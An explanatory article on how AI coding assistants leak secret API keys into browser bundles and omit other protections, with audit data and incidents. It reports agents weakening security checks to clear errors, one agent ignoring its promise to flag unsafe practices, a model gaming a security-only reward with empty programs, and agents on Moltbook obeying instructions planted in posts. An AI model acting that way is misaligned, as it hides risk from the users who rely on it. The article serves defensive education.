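# Exposed keys and other security omissions in AI-written code, and how reviewers catch them

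## Which keys may be in the browser and which may not

A code assistant is a language model, often working as an agent, that writes or edits code from plain-language instructions. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to a code assistant and accepting the code with little or no reading. Software made this way often does what its maker asked for but lacks protections the maker never mentioned, such as a login check or a rule about who may read which records.

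An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. An API key is a string that the calling program sends with each request to identify the account to bill and the permissions that apply. Some keys can be public without harm. A secret key must stay on a server, because anyone who has it can spend money, read private data or act as the application. It can't be in the client side of a web application, which runs on the visitor's own device, because the visitor can read everything there.

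Suppose a user asks an assistant for a web page where visitors can chat with a language model. The assistant writes an input box, a list of replies and a few lines that call OpenAI's API directly from the browser. The page works, but it gives the user's secret key to everyone who opens it.

### The key's path from settings file to browser

The assistant has put the key in a settings file named `.env`, which is where most tutorials put it. The key here is a fake:

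```
VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY=sk-FAKE-0000
```

The chat code does not contain the key. It refers to the setting by name:

```js
import OpenAI from "openai";

const client = new OpenAI({
  apiKey: import.meta.env.VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY,
  dangerouslyAllowBrowser: true,
});

export async function ask(question) {
  const reply = await client.responses.create({
    model: "gpt-5.5",
    input: question,
  });
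  return reply.output_text;
}
```

Before the site goes online, a build tool (in this project Vite, a popular one) combines the source files and compresses them into one or a few JavaScript files, the bundle. During that step it swaps the name of the setting for its actual value. This is build-time substitution, and it amounts to find-and-replace. Somewhere in the bundle there is now a line like this:

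```js
const c=new O({apiKey:"sk-FAKE-0000",dangerouslyAllowBrowser:!0});
```

The site sends the bundle to every browser that loads the page. A visitor can find the key by opening the network panel in the browser's developer tools, which lists each file the page loads and each request it makes. The key is in the text of the bundle. It is also in the header of every chat request, because the browser has to send it to OpenAI to get an answer. The visitor needs no account or special software.

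OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* rules out this design for browsers and mobile apps, because a stranger with the key can run up charges and may reach account data. The company's JavaScript library will not run in a browser unless the programmer sets the option `dangerouslyAllowBrowser`, as the assistant did here. A public chat page is not among the few situations in which OpenAI says the option might be tolerable, which are an internal tool with trusted users, a credential of very limited scope, and temporary debugging with short-lived keys.

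### What the name of a setting does

Vite puts a setting from `.env` into client-side code only if its name begins with `VITE_`, according to its *Env Variables and Modes* page. In the page's example, a file defines `VITE_SOME_KEY` and `DB_PASSWORD`, and browser code can read the first but gets `undefined` for the second. The page also warns against putting API keys in `VITE_` settings.

Next.js, a framework whose applications have both a server part and a browser part, follows the same rule with a different prefix. Settings are available only on the server by default, but Next.js copies those whose names begin with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` into the browser bundle when it builds the application. If the owner later changes one of these settings, the published application keeps the old value until someone builds it again.

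People commonly make two opposite mistakes about settings files. The first is to believe that any value in `.env` is secret, whatever its name. This belief seems to come from sound advice about a different problem, keeping keys out of the code repository. OpenAI recommends environment variables (named settings kept outside the code) for this purpose, and Anthropic adds that developers must list the `.env` file in `.gitignore`, the list of files that the version-control program Git leaves out. Neither measure affects what the build tool writes into the bundle, so every visitor to the chat page can receive the key even when the `.env` file is correctly kept out of Git.

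Vite does not put every setting in the bundle. A reviewer who thinks it does will raise a false alarm over each database password in a `.env` file.

If the assistant had named the setting `OPENAI_API_KEY`, the browser code would have received `undefined` and the chat would have failed. Adding the `VITE_` prefix makes the chat work but also publishes the key, so someone who checks only whether the page works will see the change as a bug fix.

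A name without the usual public prefix doesn't guarantee that a setting stays out of the browser. Vite lets a project choose a different prefix. According to Next.js, values listed in the `env` block of `next.config.js` always go into the bundle, whatever their names. A key can also reach the browser without the build tool inserting it into the code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes an authorized security test of about 2,000 web assets at one organization, 113 of which served working credentials. In two cases, the page fetched its configuration from a public address after loading, and the reply contained login credentials in plain text. Server code can also write a secret into the data it sends with a page. Because a setting's name only indicates how the build tool will treat it, reviewers have to check separately what the server sends.

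### Why disguising the key fails

If the key has to be in the bundle, it is tempting to scramble it. The weakest version is encoding, which rewrites a string in another alphabet and involves no secret at all. The fake key in the common Base64 encoding is `c2stRkFLRS0wMDAw`, and every browser has a built-in function that turns it back:

```js
const apiKey = atob("c2stRkFLRS0wMDAw"); // "sk-FAKE-0000"
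```

Encrypting a key in the browser does not keep it secret, because the page must be able to decrypt it without help from the visitor, so the decryption key must be within the page's reach too. One application that Gorijala examined had an encrypted configuration with its decryption key three lines away in the same file. Decrypting it took one call to the function that the application itself used, and the contents were enough to fetch any user's name and email address. Of the 113 applications with exposed credentials, 16 had encrypted configurations in their bundles. Their codebases were unrelated, and Gorijala suspects a shared library or template. These figures cover one company's software, not AI-written code in particular.

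Fetching the decryption key from a server at the last moment adds little protection, because the server would have to give it to anyone who loads the page. Even if the API key were perfectly disguised in the bundle, OpenAI's API accepts only the real key, so the browser would still have to send it in the request header, where the network panel shows it.

Compression does not hide a key either, because it shortens variable names but leaves the text of strings unchanged, as the one-line example above shows. Disguising a key can, however, mislead the people on the owner's side. Gorijala points out that a reviewer who sees encryption tends to move on, and that a program searching for plain-text keys will not find an encrypted one.

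### Which keys are safe in public

Users can read any key stored in their browser, so the only keys that belong there are those that let a stranger do little. Issuers make publishable keys for this purpose. Users are meant to see them, and they are safe only while the service behind them enforces its own access rules. The classification below follows OpenAI, Stripe's *API keys*, Supabase's *API keys* and Firebase, and it follows Gorijala for OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons.

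| Credential | May it be public? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key (OpenAI and similar) | No | The holder can make requests at the owner's expense. |
| Stripe secret key (`sk_`) or restricted key (`rk_`) | No | A secret key has every permission on the account. A restricted key has fewer, and is still private. |
| Stripe publishable key (`pk_`) | Yes | It can turn card details into a token. It cannot charge a card or read account data. |
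| Supabase secret key (`sb_secret_`, formerly `service_role`) | No | It bypasses the database's row-level security. |
| Supabase publishable key (`sb_publishable_`, formerly `anon`) | Yes, on a condition | Every table it can reach needs row-level security with correct rules. |
| Firebase configuration, including its API key | Yes, on a condition | Security Rules must control access, and the key must work only for Firebase services. |
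| OAuth client secret | No | It lets the holder log in as the application itself. The client ID beside it may be public. |

Stripe, a payment company, has the simplest setup because its publishable key is limited in what it can do by design, without any configuration by the owner. If the chat page took payments, a reviewer would only need to confirm that the key in the bundle starts with `pk_`.

Supabase is harder. It is a hosted database service that browsers can query directly, and its publishable key is exactly as powerful as the rules on the database permit. Row-level security is the name for those rules, which decide row by row what each user may read or change. Say the chat page stores conversations in a table called `messages`, with a column for the owner of each row. Two statements protect reading:

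```sql
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "Users read their own messages"
on messages for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );
```

Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that a policy works like a condition the database adds to every query. If a visitor's browser asks for all messages, a policy can make the database return only those whose `user_id` is the visitor's. Adding, changing and deleting rows require separate policies. The publishable key gives access to nothing if row-level security is on and there are no policies, but if row-level security is off, it gives access to every row of any table that its database role has permission to use. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that row-level security was off at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose bundle contained a publishable key.

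Grants are checked first and decide whether a role may read or write a table at all. Policies then decide which rows it may read or write. For years Supabase gave the roles behind the publishable key full grants on every new table in the default schema, so anyone with the key could open a table if its maker forgot to turn on row-level security. Supabase began to reverse this default for new projects on May 30, 2026, and set October 30 as the date for existing projects (Supabase, 2026). Tables created before the change keep their old grants.

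Data can still be exposed when row-level security is switched on. A policy for signed-out visitors with the condition `true` opens every row to everyone who has a grant. A database view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, bypasses the policies of the tables beneath it unless its creator sets an option. A reviewer who finds a Supabase publishable key in a bundle therefore learns almost nothing about whether data is exposed, and needs to check the database.

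A Supabase secret key does not belong in the browser bundle, and reviewers can identify one by its prefix. The older `anon` and `service_role` keys are easier to confuse because both are long strings that begin with `eyJ`. Supabase rejects a secret key when the request appears to come from a browser, which helps developers notice the mistake. But the check reads only the `User-Agent` header, which the caller sets, and Supabase warns that an attacker can still use the key from other tools.

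Firebase, Google's platform for web and mobile apps, also sends a configuration to every browser. The API key in it routes requests to the right project but does not control access. Security Rules determine which users may reach which data, and App Check determines which apps may make requests. Firebase also says that the key's list of permitted services should include only Firebase-related ones and, in particular, should exclude the Generative Language API, which programs use to call Google's Gemini models.

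Google had long told developers that keys of this type were not secret, so developers put them in web pages. Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that a scan of millions of websites found nearly 3,000 such keys, originally deployed for services like Google Maps, that now also worked for Gemini. Anyone with one of these keys could read uploaded files and charge model use to the owner. The keys gained this access when Gemini was enabled in the same Google project, without any change to the web pages. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) records that the Gemini API rejected keys without restrictions from June 19, 2026. Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key there altogether by September. A key that was safe to publish may therefore deserve a second look when its project gains new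 services.

For OAuth, the dangerous item is the client secret, a password for the application rather than for a user. Gorijala traced a case in which a bundle contained the application's ID, its client secret, the address of the target service and a second key for the company's API gateway. With those values, the login service issued a token for the application itself, and because the application had excessive permissions, the token gave access to the profiles of all its users. Browser applications don't need a client secret because they can use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The browser generates a random value for each login, sends a hash of it at the start, and sends the value itself at the end to prove that the same browser is finishing the login.

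### Moving the key to a server proxy

The chat page's key is in the first row of the table, so it has to leave the browser. The usual replacement is a server proxy, a small program on a server that holds the secret key and calls the outside service for the browser. The setting loses its prefix and becomes `OPENAI_API_KEY`, stored on the server. The browser code no longer mentions OpenAI:

```js
export async function ask(question) {
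  const reply = await fetch("/api/chat", {
    method: "POST",
    headers: { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
    body: JSON.stringify({ question }),
  });
  const { answer } = await reply.json();
  return answer;
}
```

The proxy receives requests at `/api/chat`. This version is a Next.js server route; a Vite project would need a separate server or a hosted function instead.

```js
import OpenAI from "openai";
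import { findUser, useAllowance } from "./accounts.js";

const client = new OpenAI({ apiKey: process.env.OPENAI_API_KEY });

export async function POST(request) {
  const user = await findUser(request);
  if (!user) return new Response("Please sign in", { status: 401 });

  const allowed = await useAllowance(user.id);
  if (!allowed) return new Response("Limit reached", { status: 429 });

  const { question } = await request.json();
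  const reply = await client.responses.create({
    model: "gpt-5.5",
    input: String(question).slice(0, 4000),
    max_output_tokens: 800,
  });
  return Response.json({ answer: reply.output_text });
}
```

The functions `findUser` and `useAllowance` stand for code that the application must supply, and a hasty fix leaves them out. Without them, the key is hidden but strangers can still spend the owner's money. Anyone can find the address `/api/chat` in the network panel and send it as many questions as they like from a script, and the proxy will attach the key to each one. Replacing the key would not stop them, since they never had it. Supabase likewise allows its secret keys only on servers that run their own authorization checks.

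The login check identifies the user, and the allowance caps the charges that user can run up. In the example, the server also fixes the model and the length of the exchange, so a visitor can't make a request more expensive. The account as a whole should have a spending limit too. OpenAI offers monthly limits with hard enforcement and cautions that alerts alone do not stop traffic. Even with hard enforcement, spending can run slightly over the limit, and legitimate requests fail once the account reaches it. The limit per user is still necessary because, with only an account limit, a single abuser could use it up and shut off the chat for everyone.

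A proxy also makes it practical to restrict a key to certain IP addresses, an option OpenAI offers. Without a proxy, requests come from every visitor's own address. With one, they all come from a single server, so a key restricted to that server's address won't work if someone steals it and uses it elsewhere. Sending live voice and similar traffic through the server would slow it down, so OpenAI supports temporary client secrets for these uses. The server creates one for each session and gives it to the browser, which never receives the permanent key.

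Even after these changes, anyone who saved the earlier bundle still has the old key, `sk-FAKE-0000`, which keeps working until the owner revokes (cancels) it at OpenAI.

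## Why assistants leave out protections nobody asked for

The request for a chat page didn't mention keeping the key on a server, limiting how much strangers could spend, or putting the page on the public internet. An experienced web developer would have filled in those requirements without being asked. Researchers have offered five explanations for why assistants often don't: they imitate insecure public code, their training rewards code that works, the request doesn't mention security, they aren't told where the code will run, and they leave safety steps to users who don't know about them. All five could be true, but they lead to different predictions, and some have much better evidence than others.

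### Imitation of public code

A language model learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of code and web pages, so it picks up whatever is common there. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, attributes their insecure code to this training data, since public repositories contain decades of vulnerable patterns that models learn along with the useful ones. In an example from *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), models asked for an encryption function write the encryption key into the code.

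Pasted keys are common in models' training data. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned one release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, and found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages. Nearly 1,500 were keys for the email service Mailchimp that developers had typed directly into the pages' forms and scripts. Leon did not count dead or made-up keys, which also teach a model to put keys in code because training does not distinguish them from live ones. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub projects.

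None of this proves that the pasted keys cause the models' behavior, and Leon lists later training and the contents of the prompt as other influences. If imitation matters, models should repeat particular flaws that are widespread in public code. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced one such flaw, found in a snippet for serving files with Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The snippet adds the address a visitor requests to the path of the public folder without checking the result, so a request containing `../` can fetch private files outside that folder, including one that lists the server's environment variables. The snippet appeared around 2010 and spread through community sites and learning materials. By running attacks, the team confirmed that 1,756 open-source projects contained the flaw. When they asked popular chatbots for such a server,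 76 of 80 answers had it, as did 56 of 80 when they asked for a secure one. This is only one snippet, but its path from public code into models is unusually easy to trace.

If assistants leave out protections because they imitate the code they were trained on, different models should make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models differed only marginally and made broadly the same errors. This fits imitation, but it would fit equally well if the developers of all nine models had trained them to write working code and neglected security.

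For *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) asked roughly ten models to write short programs that use Slack and Stripe. Stripe's documentation at the time recommended pasting the key into the code, while Slack's recommended an environment variable. Most of the programs had pasted keys anyway, so the safe example in Slack's documentation wasn't enough to prevent this. But within a single code editor, GPT-4o read the key from the environment in one panel and pasted it into the code in another. Its training data was the same in both panels, so imitation alone can't explain the difference.

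An agent can also copy insecure code from the nearby files it reads while editing. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code. In 96 tasks, the agent was asked to write a new web application in a repository that already held finished, unrelated ones. When those were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4% lower on average than in a repository with no other applications. The effect was far larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent filled in a missing piece of code. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version of each task than in the other, and results for the two versions differed by 35.4% on average.

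*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found almost no such effect. Six models that saw vulnerable functions reproduced the flaws only 1.0 to 5.5% more often, a difference that chance could explain. Those models received the code in the prompt, whereas the agents that Sun and colleagues tested went through a repository and chose a pattern to follow. The second setup is closer to how an assistant extends a vibe-coded project. Neither study tested exposed keys, but it would still be unwise to assume that a project with one `VITE_` secret won't gain more.

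### Training that rewards working code

Developers train code models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The usual check is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Adding a protection that no test covers does not raise the score. If this explanation is right, training on unit tests alone should improve function while security stagnates or falls, and adding a security score should reverse the damage.

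Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested this on small open models. One of their benchmarks has 85 test tasks that require building a database query from a user's input. A program that pastes the input straight into the query lets an attacker add commands to it. Before training, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, passed the security check on 88% of these tasks. After training on unit tests alone, it passed on 6%, while its functional pass rate rose from 65% to 87%. The two smaller models' security pass rates fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%.

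The result depends on the kind of flaw. On a second benchmark covering 17 types of weakness, the same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's security rate only from 39% to 35%. When Yao and colleagues rewarded tests and security together, the model passed the security check on every database task and kept a functional rate of 86%. When they rewarded only security in early experiments, a model learned to submit empty programs, which have no vulnerabilities but do nothing.

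Training with a reward that omits security does not always make code less secure. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a model whose score on security benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 54.0% when a vulnerability detector contributed to its reward. Without the detector, the score barely changed, reaching 48.1%. The rest of the reward favored code of roughly the original length and structure and involved no unit tests. The sharp decline that Yao and colleagues measured therefore probably came from rewarding code for passing tests. The 2026 paper also argues that the model could already write secure code before this training, since a reward was enough to bring out that ability.

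Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones people vibe code with, and they cannot show how a commercial model was trained. But commercial training may lean the same way for a practical reason. *AuraForge* (2026), which presents a method for generating security tests, notes that reliable security supervision is difficult to obtain at scale from real repositories. Current agents have the gap that such training would leave. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 on 186 Python tasks. It met the functional criteria on 93.0% of the tasks and the security criteria on 28.5%.

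A similar pressure acts on the agent while it works, however it was trained. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent builds the program, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. On the chat page, the loop would end as soon as the `VITE_` prefix cleared the error.

### What the assistant doesn't know and what it leaves to the user

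Leaving security out of the request seems to be only part of the cause, because assistants often write vulnerable code even when asked for secure code. Asking for secure code reduced the file-server flaw from 95% of answers to 70%. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a general instruction to follow security best practices and write production-ready code. Across five models and 50 prompts, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, and memory handling hardly improved. The models tested were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

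A narrower explanation is that the assistant doesn't know how the code will be deployed. The key in the chat page harms nobody while the page runs only on the owner's laptop, and the assistant often can't tell from the request whether the page will ever go public. If this contributes to the omissions, insecure code should show signs that the assistant thought it was writing a demonstration.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) use the term "responsibility misalignment" for a mismatch over who handles safety steps. The agent does most of the design and programming but leaves security review, deployment and maintenance to the user, who may not know that these jobs exist. The code itself may be fine, and the resulting failures should cluster in the tasks around it, such as changing a default password or listing a file in `.gitignore`.

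### An audit of 200 deployed applications

Deng and colleagues also provide the best available data for comparing these explanations on real projects. They searched GitHub for traces left by two popular tools: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Lovable, which builds applications from a description. After discarding trivial projects and tutorials, they kept only projects in which an AI tool had written the first commit (saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code.

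The authors audited the security of 200 applications, drawn at random from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditing agents proposed candidate vulnerabilities, and two authors then checked the code and the live site, keeping a candidate only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 applications, or 91% of the sample, and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The largest category was broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions they should not. It affected 64% of the applications. The count has no separate category for exposed keys.

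The 91% applies only to live, open-source web applications built almost entirely with these two tools, not to all software that contains AI-written code. The audit had no comparison group of handwritten applications, so it can't show how much of the 91% is due to the assistants.

Two authors separately examined each vulnerability, the commits that introduced it and any nearby comments, then labeled its cause without preset categories. Their initial agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then merged their labels into eight causes through discussion.

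| Cause | Vulnerabilities | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | The code lacks a protection that the request did not spell out. |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | The design includes an insecure shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration. |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | The agent protects one part of the application and misses other parts that need the same protection. |
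| Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | The agent removes an error by weakening a security control. |
| User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | Safety depends on a step that the user was supposed to take and didn't. |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | Code marked as temporary or unfinished goes live unchanged. |
| Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | A security mechanism relies on a technical detail that the model made up. |
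| Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The user asked for something unsafe, and the agent built it. |

Hidden security rules are protections that a request for code doesn't mention, such as storing passwords only in hashed form, checking input before using it, and enforcing permissions on the server. A proxy for a chat page that doesn't check whether users are logged in would break one of these rules. Leaving out such protections rarely changes anything the user can see, which helps explain why the omissions stay in the code.

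Pressure to get things working shows most clearly in the function-fix cases. When logins through Supabase kept failing in one case, the agent added a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. Renaming the chat page's setting so that the browser could read it was a similar fix. Function-fix and demo-oriented design cases together account for 274 vulnerabilities, 23.1% of the total.

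The hallucination cases show the same pressure. One application called an encryption function that Node.js does not have. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error, and the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Deng and colleagues point out that most invented functions break something visible, so someone fixes them. The 13 invented functions in the audit broke only security.

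Assistants may leave out protections because they don't know how the code will be deployed. The demo-oriented cases and the forgotten obligations give this explanation some support. One login route let in anyone who supplied a registered email address, with a note saying that password checking should be added once the database had a password field. That is harmless in a prototype. In the same study's replay experiment, adding that the code should be ready for production more than halved the rate at which flaws recurred, though similar wording in *Broken by Default* did little for older models.

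None of the five explanations covers incomplete change propagation. In one application, the agent wrote a check for API keys and applied it to a new group of addresses but left 11 older ones open. The agent had recognized the requirement, since it had just written the check. Deng and colleagues attribute such cases to memory, because an agent does not keep a complete and reliable record of a project's security requirements as the code grows. Together, these cases and the forgotten obligations account for 160 vulnerabilities.

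### Three ways a secret got out

An application in the demo-oriented group kept OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a logged-in user, in the browser's local storage. Any script that runs on the page can read that storage. Before saving a token, the application passed it through a function called `encrypt`, which in essence was this:

```js
function encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text); // Base64, for demo
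}
```

Like the Base64 version of the chat page's key, the stored tokens were no safer than plain text. This leak is narrower than the chat page's, because visitors do not all receive a shared key in the bundle. An attacker needs to get a script onto the page or gain access to the device. But 54% of the audited applications had some injection flaw, a category that includes ways of planting such scripts. Whoever or whatever wrote "for demo" in the comment knew that Base64 was a stand-in, so ignorance of encryption is a poor explanation here.

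In another project, the user had instructed the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher so that the key could safely go into Git. The instruction was in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that Claude Code reads as standing instructions. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. This version shifted characters by one or two places depending on their position, and a comment beside the key gave the rule. The stored value began with `ul-qtpl-`. Reversing the shifts gives `sk-proj-`, the standard opening of an OpenAI project key, and the rest of the key can be recovered the same way. The agent should have objected, but it carried out the instruction faithfully. A more complete request or better knowledge of the deployment would not have helped, because the user had thought about protecting the key and had chosen a method that does not work.

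In the backup case, the leak came from a missing line in `.gitignore`, not from faulty code. An application exported its database to files in a `backups` folder and relied on the user to keep that folder out of Git. The user committed it to a public GitHub repository, exposing people's names, email addresses and hashed passwords. An agent that can edit the project's files could have added the line when it wrote the export function, instead of leaving the step to a user who didn't know about it.

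### What labels assigned afterwards can't prove

A label such as "hidden security rules" describes how the finished code differs from safe code, but not why the model produced it. A model might leave out a check because it had seen thousands of unprotected examples or because its training had rewarded only passing tests, and the resulting code would look the same. Imitation is not among the eight causes, but its absence is not evidence against it, because a repository does not record where a pattern came from. The high agreement between the authors shows that they applied their labels consistently, not that the labels name the true cause.

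The counts also depend on what people and agents wrote down. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only when it survived in the repository or in a comment, so nine is a minimum. The same limit applies to their other labels. If the token code had not included a comment about a demo, they might well have classified it under hidden security rules. Some of the 658 cases probably belong elsewhere, so that category is best read as an upper limit on omissions that nobody mentioned.

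Models that leave out a protection often have the relevant knowledge, but the task does not prompt them to use it. Classifying hidden security rules as "knowledge defects" suggests that the models did not know better, and the evidence is against that as a general explanation. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence on its own, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

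Testing whether training causes these omissions requires changing the training, as Yao and colleagues did. They showed that rewarding a model only for passing tests can make it stop including a protection it previously supplied. Whether this happened to the models behind Claude Code or Lovable is unknown.

### People make the same omissions

Human developers make these mistakes too. They pasted the keys found in Common Crawl and wrote the file-server recipe that chatbots now repeat. Akhoundali and colleagues found that when some developers raised security concerns about that recipe in online discussions, most participants did not back them. Testing the recipe in a browser also misled people, because browsers remove `../` from an address before sending it, which hides the flaw.

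Direct comparisons don't settle whether assistants or human developers write less secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarizes a study by Asare and colleagues that gave GitHub Copilot, an early code assistant, situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the fix, but less consistently than a human would. This comparison is biased against the humans because the study used only cases in which they had made the mistake. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, cite one user study in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code and another that found no significant difference. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that recent studies consistently find more security problems in model-written code than in human baselines.

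Most of these explanations also apply to people in some form. Programmers copy insecure examples, work from vague requests, and take shortcuts to get a demonstration running. A freelancer who doesn't know where a program will run can leave out the same protections an assistant does, although the freelancer is more likely to ask. Reinforcement learning on unit tests is specific to models. Bad habits also spread differently with models, because a model that learns to put keys in browser code can repeat the mistake in the projects of everyone who uses it.

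The mismatch over safety steps comes from the way vibe coding is done. Conventional teams also forget plans and leave temporary code behind, as Deng and colleagues observe, but requirement checks, code review and release approval give them several chances to notice. Half of the applications in the corpus went from first to last commit in 8.4 days or less, which leaves little time for such checks. A user who can't read the code couldn't have carried them out anyway.

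## Reported incidents

### Secret keys in the bundle

The mistake in the chat page has cost several owners thousands of dollars. One was a physician and product manager, not a professional developer, who built a medical app called CortexScope with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner describes telling the agent in advance to flag unsafe practices and propose safer alternatives. The agent confirmed these instructions in writing. It then produced a Vite configuration of this kind:

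```js
define: {
  "process.env.GEMINI_API_KEY": JSON.stringify(process.env.GEMINI_API_KEY),
}
```

Vite's `define` option also substitutes values at build time, replacing specified text in the browser code with the value assigned to it. The setting has no `VITE_` prefix, so a reviewer who searches only for that prefix would miss it. The agent gave no warning. Strangers took the key from the published code and ran up about $6,700 in charges before the owner revoked it. The owner gives no dates and doesn't explain how the charges were discovered, so the account doesn't show how long the key was public. The evidence for the agent's role is the owner's word and logs the owner offered to share.

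Two other owners described the theft in more detail but said less about who wrote the code. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, forum user wandering_weasel (2026) describes running a small app for video creators, with a shared Gemini key in a `VITE_` setting for users who hadn't supplied their own. On April 21, 2026, the owner noticed a charge of about $2,200. Google's dashboard showed roughly 100,000 successful requests in one day, after a month of almost none, and about 1.25 million failed ones. The owner attributed the failures to a script that tried different request formats until one was accepted.

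Traffic to the app's own server stayed flat because whoever had the key was calling Gemini directly, so visitor numbers alone would not have revealed the misuse. After finding the charge, the owner revoked the key, removed the payment card and took the app offline.

A week later, someone used another owner's key to spend about $6,000 in some 40 minutes. The owner's post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), describes a prototype that had been idle since November. The owner had set a budget alert, believing it would stop the spending, but it only sent a notification. Charges continued until Google's automated systems suspended the project. Five payment notices arrived that afternoon, and within hours the owner had deleted every remaining Google Cloud project in the account.

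The prototype started from sample code the owner had exported from Google AI Studio, a site for building with Gemini. The owner had deliberately kept the key out of the source code, in a `.env` file, but the `VITE_` prefix published it anyway. Neither of these two owners says that a code assistant wrote the faulty lines, and the sample could have been an ordinary template. Both were asking Google for refunds, which gave them a reason to stress how careful they had been. Of the three, only CortexScope is a documented case of an agent publishing a secret key.

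### Google keys that changed status

The idle prototype's key was made for Gemini and had to be kept secret from the start, so checking the bundle before release would have caught it. The owner blamed a different problem, which Leon had disclosed in February 2026, in which Google keys that were safe to publish later began to work for Gemini. A check before release would have correctly passed the keys in Leon's scan, because they could do little harm at that time.

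Google used one key format for Maps and Gemini, and a new key worked by default for every service enabled in its project. If a colleague enabled Gemini in the same project for an unrelated experiment, an old Maps key could therefore become a Gemini credential. Google sent no notice when this happened. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes that this is easy to do by accident.

Some of the 2,863 keys that Leon's team at Truffle Security found belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. The team reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025, and Google replied four days later that the behavior was intended. The team then sent examples from Google's own websites. One key had been on a product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and Gemini now accepted it. Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2, and in January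 as a privilege escalation, a flaw that lets someone do more than their permissions should allow. Truffle Security makes a tool for finding leaked keys, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Google's change of position confirms the central claim.

The owner of a small family tire shop in Brazil reported a bill of about $14,000 after a Maps key became able to call Gemini. In the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, another user evidently asked about rate limits in the shop's application, and the owner replied that they wouldn't have helped because the abuse never passed through the application. A human developer who followed Google's instructions exactly would have had the same exposure.

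### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, was mistakenly launched in late January 2026 without row-level security in its database. Its bundle also contained a publishable key, which is meant to be public. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the key within minutes while browsing the site as ordinary visitors, and confirmed that the database gave outsiders the same access as an administrator.

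The database held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in to Moltbook, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Strangers could also edit any post on the site. This is more serious than vandalism because Moltbook's readers are AI agents, and some of them will follow instructions inserted into a post.

Wiz and the site's maintainer closed the holes in several rounds:

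| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the maintainer. |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that strangers can read the table of agents. |
| 23:29 | The first fix closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators. |
| February 1, 00:13 | The second fix closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows. |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit posts. |
| 00:44 | The third fix blocks editing. |
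| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses from a sign-up list. |
| 01:00 | The final fix closes the remaining tables. |

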